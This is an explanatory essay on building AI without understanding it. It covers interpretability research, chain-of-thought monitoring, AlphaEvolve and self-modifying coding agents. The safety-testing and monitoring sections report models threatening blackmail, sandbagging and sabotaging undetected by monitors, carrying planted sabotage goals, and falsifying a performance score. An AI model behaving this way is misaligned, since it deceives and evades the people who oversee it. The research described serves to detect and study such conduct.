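Yudkowsky's writings show a gradual change. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), he noted that neural networks had been failing to produce real AI for thirty years, and mocked people who still sold them as a revolutionary idea. He added that the failures alone didn't justify any conclusion.

The same year, he wrote a passage that has held up far better than the jokes about neural networks. In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he counted neural networks and evolutionary programming among the most powerful techniques AI had, but objected that the networks were opaque and that evolved code does what its makers ask under the tested circumstances but may also do something else. His "nightmare scenario" was a world with a stock of mature, powerful methods that could be combined into a dangerous AI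 but not a safe one.

In 2021, when he criticised Cotra's forecast, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected some new method to replace existing neural networks if advanced AI took until 2050, but he allowed that if the world ended in 2025, the technology responsible might be very similar to what already existed. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he guessed that scaling it up would not be enough to produce general intelligence. In his 2023 TED talk he described AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that developers nudge until they start working, and his "wild guess" was that something smarter than humanity would arrive after "zero to two" more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. By several accounts he has admitted that he underestimated neural networks. Some people remember him being surprised when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion in 2016, but this is their recollection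 and not a dated statement of his.

By 2025 he had made the change part of his argument. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares write that developers grow AIs instead of building them, and that developers understand the growing process, gradient descent, but not what grows. They conclude that humanity "does not need to understand intelligence" to produce machines smarter than itself. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the book's website, argues that gradient descent has already taken people a long way without such understanding, and that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. According to the page, understanding "may or may not be helpful in practice", but the idea that people need it first "doesn't hold water".

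This rejects the necessity claim more firmly than Yudkowsky's 2008 concession did, but leaves the economy claim open. One critic of the book objects that it never shows how correlations in data could add up to intelligence, and that people do know what an AI does, because it is a program that finds correlations. The first objection has some force, since past progress doesn't guarantee that gradient descent can get all the way to intelligence. But "it finds correlations" describes how an AI is trained. The same description fits AIs that translate, play chess or do mathematics, so it doesn't explain how any of them works.

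### A proof that learning cannot succeed

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation but deny that this makes it practical to reproduce.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who enjoys ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she can use from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The examples contain no mistakes, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

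probability that A's behaviour is human-like ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n).

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B(s)| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 are human-like, a program that chooses at random succeeds 1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a margin, ε(n), that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complicated. She doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

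Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is *intractable*, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody provides examples that each consist of a string of bits and a one-bit answer, and promises that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program always predicts the answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. It sounds easy, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that it is intractable (on an assumption that nearly all computer scientists accept). The argument then goes as follows:

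1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle. Treat its strings as situations and its answers as behaviours, and give the examples to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist, because the promise rules out anything in between. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such predictor.
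5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. She can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems human-like in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They tell anyone impressed by a particular system that "you are not testing it critically enough". They also reject what they call *makeism*, which includes the belief that people can build cognition and the belief that building it is enough to explain it. If their theorem is right, it rules out Dr. Ingenia's project, but it doesn't support the view that people should understand intelligence and then build it.

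Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in the proof, which uses the letter D with two meanings. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, D stands for human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people playing chess, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. In step 2, D stands for any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. A learning method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle, in which case the contradiction doesn't arise.

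The proof is valid if Dr. Ingenia's method must work on every such distribution, but then it shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the output from examples. The proof would matter only if human behaviour were also impossible to learn from examples.

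Guerzhoy also shows that the argument leads to false conclusions when applied to other tasks. If human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, the same steps "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the pictures, yet computers have been doing so since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A problem isn't necessarily hard just because it belongs to a family that contains hard problems. Satisfying a long list of logical conditions at once is intractable in general, but easy if each condition mentions only two facts. The puzzle of the hidden bits likewise goes from hopeless to easy when the score becomes more informative.

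To repair the proof, somebody would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to deal with *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern that a learning method finds more readily than others. No method is best for every problem, but a method can suit a particular problem very well, as the networks that first succeeded on ImageNet suited photographs. Similarly, a child can learn to behave like the people around her from a limited sample of their behaviour because her brain has strong inductive biases.

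Another possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from their results. Guerzhoy replies that people can't run just any algorithm in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning becomes easier if the data include what they write down. If somebody encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person could learn to predict the result.

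Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved learning can't succeed. This seems right. The theorem fails to show that human-like AI is out of reach, but that doesn't mean today's methods will achieve it.

### *The Bitter Lesson* and the missing theory

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of the field. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but the programs then stopped improving. Simpler programs that relied on search or learning overtook them as computers got faster. He thought the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and people should build in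 only the methods for discovering those contents.

Sutton's argument reverses the economy claim, because it implies that using one's understanding of thinking is less efficient in the long run. The history supports him when people write that understanding in by hand, as with rules about good chess moves or the facts in Cyc. It supports him less well when people use what they know to choose a better learner. The ImageNet networks had a structure suited to pictures, people invented the transformer, and in some years better training methods have saved as much as faster computers have. These are also insights, though none is a theory of intelligence.

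*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) defends a larger role for the study of human minds. It recommends building more structure into neural networks, or having them learn it from related tasks, so that they learn in a more human way. It argues that reverse-engineering human intelligence will keep helping AI as long as natural intelligence is the best example of intelligence available. This is a moderate version of the economy claim, and the paper calls AI that ignores psychology "perfectly reasonable". The condition has become harder to meet since 2016, because people are no longer the best example in some subjects.

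Sceptics who think something essential is still missing include some of the people who made neural networks successful. Sutton said in 2025 that language models mostly imitate people when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He wants machines that learn to predict how the physical world changes. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, disputed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is a general intelligence, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

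These critics may be right that language models will stall. But Sutton and LeCun disagree with the models' developers about what to train and what to train it on, and both would still leave the machine to learn most of what it knows. If either succeeded, he would have a better theory of learning and, quite possibly, another system whose workings he couldn't explain. Marcus comes closer to the old demand for understanding, because somebody has to decide which symbols and rules go into the systems he proposes. His case was stronger when networks failed at tasks that seemed to need explicit reasoning, such as advanced mathematics. It now rests more on their unreliability, and fixing that may take a better theory or only better training.

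## A neural network that learned to add, and how researchers worked out its method

The people who train a neural network may not know how it works, but someone may find out later. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that works out which computations a trained neural network performs. In one of its most complete results, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a very small transformer to add without giving it a method. Some of the engineers in Yudkowsky's parable wanted to do the same. The researchers then worked out which method the network had learned.

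The task was addition modulo 113. The network received two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and had to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so the correct answer for 100 + 50 was 37. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and tested it on the rest. The network had a single layer and about 226,000 parameters, going by the dimensions they give.

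The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on sums it had not seen, so it had only memorised answers. After about 10,000 rounds of training, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call *grokking*. To solve unseen sums, the network must have had some method, and Nanda and colleagues looked for it in the parameters.

### Adding by rotation

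The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds two numbers by adding their angles:

1. It converts a and b into the coordinates of two points on the circle, (cos wa, sin wa) and (cos wb, sin wb). Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so adding 113 to a number always leads back to the same point.
2. It combines the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

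   cos w(a+b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

   sin w(a+b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

3. It gives every possible answer c a score:

   score(c) = cos w(a+b) × cos wc + sin w(a+b) × sin wc = cos w(a+b−c).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b or differs from it by 113, so the right answer gets the highest score.

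An ordinary clock makes a small example, with 12 numbers instead of 113 and w equal to 30°. To find the time three hours after 10 o'clock, put 10 at 300°, which has coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, which has coordinates (0, 1). Then

cos w(a+b) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87,

sin w(a+b) = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The answer 1 lies at 30°, with coordinates (0.87, 0.5), so its score is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answer 2 scores 0.87, 4 scores 0, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

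With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together. If the network used only one value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. An answer close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

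### Testing the explanation

An elegant explanation can still be wrong, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network to see whether the results matched their account:

- They removed the waves belonging to one circle from the scores. The error rose sharply, whichever of the five circles they chose.
- They removed everything except the waves belonging to the five circles. The error fell by 70%, so the rest had been doing slightly more harm than good.
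- They found that 433 of the network's 512 internal units, or neurons, closely followed a simple formula with a single value of k. When they replaced the output of these neurons with the formula's, the error rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same.
- They blocked the ten signals (a cosine and a sine for each circle) that pass from the neurons to the scores. The network then did worse than random guessing.

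This is mechanistic understanding, and it came after the network was working. It isn't quite complete, since the five waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores and 79 neurons fit the formula less well. The researchers also had a great deal of help, because they knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute and mathematicians had worked out the relevant trigonometry long before.

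Once Nanda and colleagues knew which waves mattered, they could remove them from earlier versions of the network to see when it had begun to rely on them. Up to about round 1,400, the network could do its training sums without them. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400 it came to depend on them more and more, although its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded and accuracy on unseen sums jumped. Training put pressure on the network to keep its parameters small, and the wave method needs smaller ones than memorising does. The method had therefore been forming gradually for thousands of rounds before it showed in the test scores. But the researchers needed the finished network to know which waves to look for, and they had no way to predict when such a jump would happen.

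### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks learn the same sums differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. Some added angles, which the researchers call the Clock method. Others used a method nobody had described before, which the researchers call the Pizza.

A Pizza network also puts the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. On a clock face, 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 8 and 6 all add up to 2, and each pair's halfway point lies on the straight line from 1 to 7. For pairs that add up to 3, the line is turned slightly. The network can find the answer by working out which thin slice of the pizza contains the halfway point.

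The method fails when the two numbers lie opposite each other. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the one between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the score shows the problem:

score(c) = |cos w(a−b)/2| × cos w(a+b−c).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle, and when it reaches zero, every answer gets the same score. Using several circles helps because numbers opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut one of these networks down to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and the complete network got them all right.

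A small difference in design decides which method a network learns. The Clock has to multiply coordinates, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. This is the part that moves information between positions in the text. The Pizza only needs absolute values, which the other layers can easily calculate. When Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza. Wider networks switched at a different attention strength.

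Many networks used neither method. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the others for later research. These results confirm what Nanda and colleagues found about their own network, but also show that an explanation of one network may not apply to another, even when both do the same simple task perfectly.

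### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A production language model is far larger and does many things besides adding. It is also harder to take apart, because a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, where they worked. Their method has four steps:

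1. They train a replacement for parts of the model. It imitates the original, but uses 30 million *features*, units that mostly stay inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas or a number ending in 9.
2. They give it a prompt and draw a diagram of which features affect which others, and how these lead to the answer.
3. They remove the weaker connections and group features with similar meanings.
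4. They suppress or swap features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other finds its last digit. In the first, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is Claude's answer.

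This is partly a lookup table, since the model has memorised the sums of single digits, but it uses the table in many situations besides ordinary arithmetic problems. For example, Claude might be reading a list of references and have to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal first appeared was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the same feature for 6 + 9 is active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

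Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But when they traced how it had reached the answer in that conversation, they found the same two routes as before. They think the model learned to describe addition from descriptions people had written, and learned to add through a different part of the same training. People may be no better at describing how they catch a ball. So researchers can't rely on a model's description of how it works in place of examining its internal computation.

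Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish the successes. Even in those cases, they write, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, and the method takes the original's attention as given instead of explaining it. With practice, a researcher could usually form a clear picture of one prompt within an hour or two, not counting the time to check it. The team warned that their methods would very probably miss computations that matter for safety, so an audit that found no problem would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

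### Words that Claude doesn't write down

More recently, researchers have looked for what a model is representing without tracing every connection. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*. It uses derivatives, as backpropagation does, but to measure how a slight change in the model's internal activity would affect the words it produces, now or later. Averaging these effects over a thousand texts gives each token in the vocabulary a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to produce that token. Researchers can then list the tokens whose patterns are strongest in the model's activity at any point.

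In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Claude wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In another, Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. This is good evidence that the model uses these patterns to reach its answer.

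Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns to a *global workspace*, which in a theory from neuroscience is a small channel that makes a few pieces of information available to many parts of the brain. Swapping the pattern for "France" for the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, so several processes must use the same pattern. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), when the researchers remove the strongest of these patterns, Claude still writes fluently and finds facts in a passage, but it almost loses the ability to reason in several steps.

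These patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in Claude's internal activity. They may be especially important, but the lens reveals little about the rest, and its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers. The lens also detects only concepts that fit into a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer ones. Its output is a list of words, which is a different kind of explanation from the formulas for addition modulo 113. "Nine" followed by "seven" shows that Claude squared 3 and then subtracted 2, but not how it did either step.

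The lens is still useful in safety tests. In one scenario, Claude is an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened to blackmail him, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was reading the emails. When the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic suggests that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. This seems likely, although suppressing the words might also have disturbed its judgement in other ways.

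### Monitoring written reasoning

An easier way to see some of a model's reasoning is to read its *chain of thought*, the intermediate steps that many language models write before they answer. A person or another model can check these steps for signs of misbehaviour. They are more informative than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, because the model writes them before the answer and can use them to reach it. But they may not include everything that influences the answer. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers, including its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile".

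In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought had become less reliable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it for most lengths of output.

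In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so Astra may be able to evade the monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. But the low number of flags is less reassuring than it would be for a model that could not evade monitors, because it includes only the misbehaviour they caught. OpenAI concludes that researchers need auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

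Design changes could make the problem worse. Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that advanced AI might need no mysterious insight, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable, because even if OpenAI did not extend the technique, others might.

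### Is understanding catching up?

There is a reasonable case that researchers are getting better at understanding neural networks. In 2023, explaining how a one-layer network did one kind of sum was a notable achievement. By 2026, researchers could follow some of the reasoning that a commercial model did not write out, and were using the results in safety audits. The methods are also becoming easier to use. Anthropic released code for the Jacobian lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

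Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are less confident in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They warn that the *interpretability gap*, the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow. They also distinguish research that aims at complete mechanistic understanding from research that seeks only what is useful for a particular safety task. Nanda and colleagues came close to complete understanding of a tiny network, but the work on Claude is much nearer to the second kind.

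The gap between building and understanding is probably widening, at least when measured by the share of a model's abilities that somebody can explain. Developers add abilities by the thousand, while researchers explain them one prompt at a time. The Pizza algorithm also shows that even a modest change in design can make an old explanation wrong. Barez and colleagues list transferring methods to new designs among the open problems.

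For safety, however, how much of a model researchers can explain may matter less than whether they can explain the right parts. Thompson and Layzell never explained how their evolved circuit measured time, but they understood enough to rule out one kind of failure. The equivalent for a language model would be a reliable way to detect deception, even if nobody could explain how the model writes poetry. The Jacobian lens has given some encouraging results. It showed "secretly" and "fraud" in a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, even when the code looked unremarkable. It also showed "manipulation" while Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score. But in the first case the researchers had planted the goal, and in the second anyone who read the edited file could have seen what the model was doing. Neither result shows how often the lens would miss a harmful aim that nobody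 suspected.

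## AlphaEvolve and self-modifying agents: evolution guided by language models

Gradient descent found the parameters of the networks that Nanda, Lindsey and their colleagues analyzed, but people chose the architecture, learning rule and training data. In *AI-GAs*, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) proposed having an algorithm search for those too. He called such an algorithm an *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, and thought it more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, though he was very unsure.

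Clune describes hand design as a process in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them. He lists more than fifty candidates, such as attention, planning and several kinds of memory, and expects others that nobody has thought of. With fifty optional blocks, there are 2^50, or about a million billion, ways just to choose which to include. A block that works well with some blocks may also fail with others.

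Clune had two reasons to back search. One was the trend Sutton described in *The Bitter Lesson*. In computer vision, for instance, systems that learned everything had overtaken partly hand-designed ones from about 2012. The other was natural selection. Clune wrote that an AI-GA is "the only approach that we are certain can work", because evolution has already produced intelligence. This is the argument from evolution again, with the same weakness, since nobody knows how lucky our ancestors were or how much computing the process needs. Clune accepted that evolution on Earth took an unfathomable amount of computing, but he hoped to find out what made it productive and reproduce only that, without a planet-sized computer.

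An AI-GA has three parts:

1. It searches for network architectures.
2. It searches for learning algorithms. A slow outer process selects learners that pick up new tasks quickly, as evolution produced brains that learn within a lifetime.
3. It generates the environments in which the learners train.

Clune denied that this was an "evolutionary approach", because gradient descent could also run the outer process. He also worried that the label would put off colleagues who had decided evolutionary methods were worthless.

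### Problems that change along with their solvers

Clune thought the third part was the hardest. Measuring intelligence and keeping whichever environments raise it would give no guidance to a search that starts from something very simple. He borrowed an example from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who imagined breeding bacteria for their performance on IQ tests. Every bacterium would score zero, so the scores would give no basis for choosing between them. Selecting for a score can also lead a search away from its goal. Microwave ovens came out of work on radar, and rewarding engineers for heating food faster would probably not have produced them.

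His answer was *open-ended search*, which has no final target and keeps producing new challenges along with solutions to them. He and his colleagues had built a small example called POET, in which a simulated robot crosses obstacle courses:

1. The computer trains a network to control the robot on an easy course.
2. Once the robot does well, the computer copies the course and changes it slightly, for instance by widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing robots.
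3. It copies the best robot for the new course and trains it there, while training continues on the old course.
4. From time to time it tries robots on each other's courses, and replaces any robot that a newcomer beats.

The last step often helped a robot that had got stuck with a poor way of moving. But POET could vary only the terrain, so it would never produce other kinds of challenges, such as a door or a game of chess.

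Hughes, Dennis and colleagues later argued, in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, and that researchers can now build open-ended systems on top of large pretrained models. They define open-endedness by two conditions, novelty and learnability. A system meets both if its later products keep surprising an observer who tries to predict them, but would have surprised the observer less after a longer time watching. Random static fails because the observer learns nothing from it, and a clock fails because it soon stops being surprising.

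The first claim is plausible, since a machine that never surprised people in an instructive way would hardly be superhuman. But it describes what such a machine would do, not how to make one. A superhuman machine trained by gradient descent alone could also satisfy the definition.

Language models have since become far more general than anything POET produced, and they fit neither of Clune's paths well. People designed their architecture and learning rule, as on the manual path, but a single training process produced most of the abilities on his list without anyone assembling them. The models learned from human writing instead of generated environments. The most successful recent work on evolution uses these models to propose mutations.

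### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a system from Google DeepMind that evolves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user supplies: a complete but possibly very crude program, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats this loop:

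1. It takes a parent program from a database, along with some other good programs as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model replies with an edit, which specifies lines to find in the parent and lines to put in their place.
4. The computer makes the edit and scores the resulting program. It can begin with easy tests, so that it wastes little time on bad candidates.
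5. It stores the program and its scores in the database.

This is the simulated evolution described earlier, except for step 3. Friedberg's Learner changed an instruction at random, whereas the language model was trained on a great deal of code and can propose a change to several connected lines at once. In the 2025 experiments, a fast version of Google's Gemini supplied most of the edits, and a slower, more capable version occasionally supplied better ones. The database also keeps some weaker programs because they differ from the best ones, so that the search doesn't settle on one design too early.

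### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

One multiplication matters because the method can be applied to itself. Each entry of a 4 × 4 matrix may be another matrix, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which is 4^6 on each side, takes six levels:

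- school method: 64^6 ≈ 68.7 billion multiplications
- Strassen: 49^6 ≈ 13.8 billion
- AlphaEvolve: 48^6 ≈ 12.2 billion

The last figure is 12% below Strassen's. Novikov and colleagues mention other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those either cannot be applied to themselves in this way or work only in two-element arithmetic. The result is less useful in practice than its fame suggests. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so the method saves nothing on matrices of real numbers at any practical size.

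AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods by gradient descent. The evaluation function ran each version of the program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The second figure captured improvements too small to change the first. After 15 successful mutations, the program had a different optimiser, new sources of random noise and extra terms in its measure of error. Anyone can use algebra to check the method it found, without trusting or understanding the search.

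Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than fifty open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and found a better one in about 20%. Some of the gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 spheres that all touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592.

### A formula for Google's data centres

The result with the clearest practical value is a short formula. Google has to assign each computing job to a machine with enough free processor capacity and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are half idle, the remaining capacity goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved program ranks machines by

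score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c),

and prefers the highest score.

Suppose a job would take half of the free processor capacity and half of the free memory on machine A. The score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B it would take 90% of the free processor capacity but only 10% of the free memory, which gives −(0.9 + 0.1 + 9 + 0.11), or about −10.1. The job goes to A because A's score is higher. The sum of c/m and m/c is smallest when c and m are equal, so these terms favour machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The c + m part favours machines with plenty of room.

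Google developed the formula in a simulator, tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and then installed it throughout its data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. They preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning partly because it performed better, and partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

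AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the whole training by 1%. Since Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's mutations, the system has slightly accelerated its own improvement. Engineers got this saving in days instead of months, but 1% is far too small to set off a runaway process by itself.

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by removing them one at a time. On the matrix problem, the search did worse when it always started from the initial program instead of building on earlier successes. It also did worse when it used only a small language model, when the prompt included no background, when the model could not improve its own instructions, and when only one part of the program could be edited. On the sphere problem, they tested only two of these changes, always starting from the initial program and leaving out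 the background, and the results were similar. So both selection and the model's knowledge contributed. They didn't try replacing the language model with random mutation, which would have measured the model's contribution more directly.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a further year of uses. The company says the system regularly helps design Google's AI chips, has cut errors in finding genetic variants by 30%, and has raised the share of power-grid problems for which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. The developer selected these successes itself. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides better evidence that the method works. It describes an open-source system of the same type that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

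### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users, whereas *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to the program that makes the edits. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice. Another tool might confuse a programming assistant, for example, even if it seems obviously useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested changes instead of requiring proof that they would help.

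They started with one *coding agent*, a language model together with ordinary code that lets it run commands and edit files. Only this code could change, because nobody retrained the language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the modifications and also attempted the problems in the main run. Each round works like this:

1. The computer chooses a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
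2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at test problems and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds that feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming problems. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, up from 20% for the first agent. SWE-bench is a collection of real faults in published software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the agents attempted the problems with OpenAI's o3-mini instead of Claude, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same agent had scored 38% on the 50 Polyglot problems used during the search. Some of that difference is expected, because an agent chosen for its score on 50 problems has usually been a little lucky on them.

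The agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a particular piece of text, and to have a language model pick the best of several attempts. Human programmers would understand all of these changes and might well have suggested them.

The improvements also carried over to a different model and to different benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its evolution. An agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the first agent's 20%.

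Zhang and colleagues ran two comparisons. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, so better agents couldn't use their skill to improve the next ones. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, there was no archive and each agent modified the latest version, so one bad change made all later progress harder. The archive helped in the main run because two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

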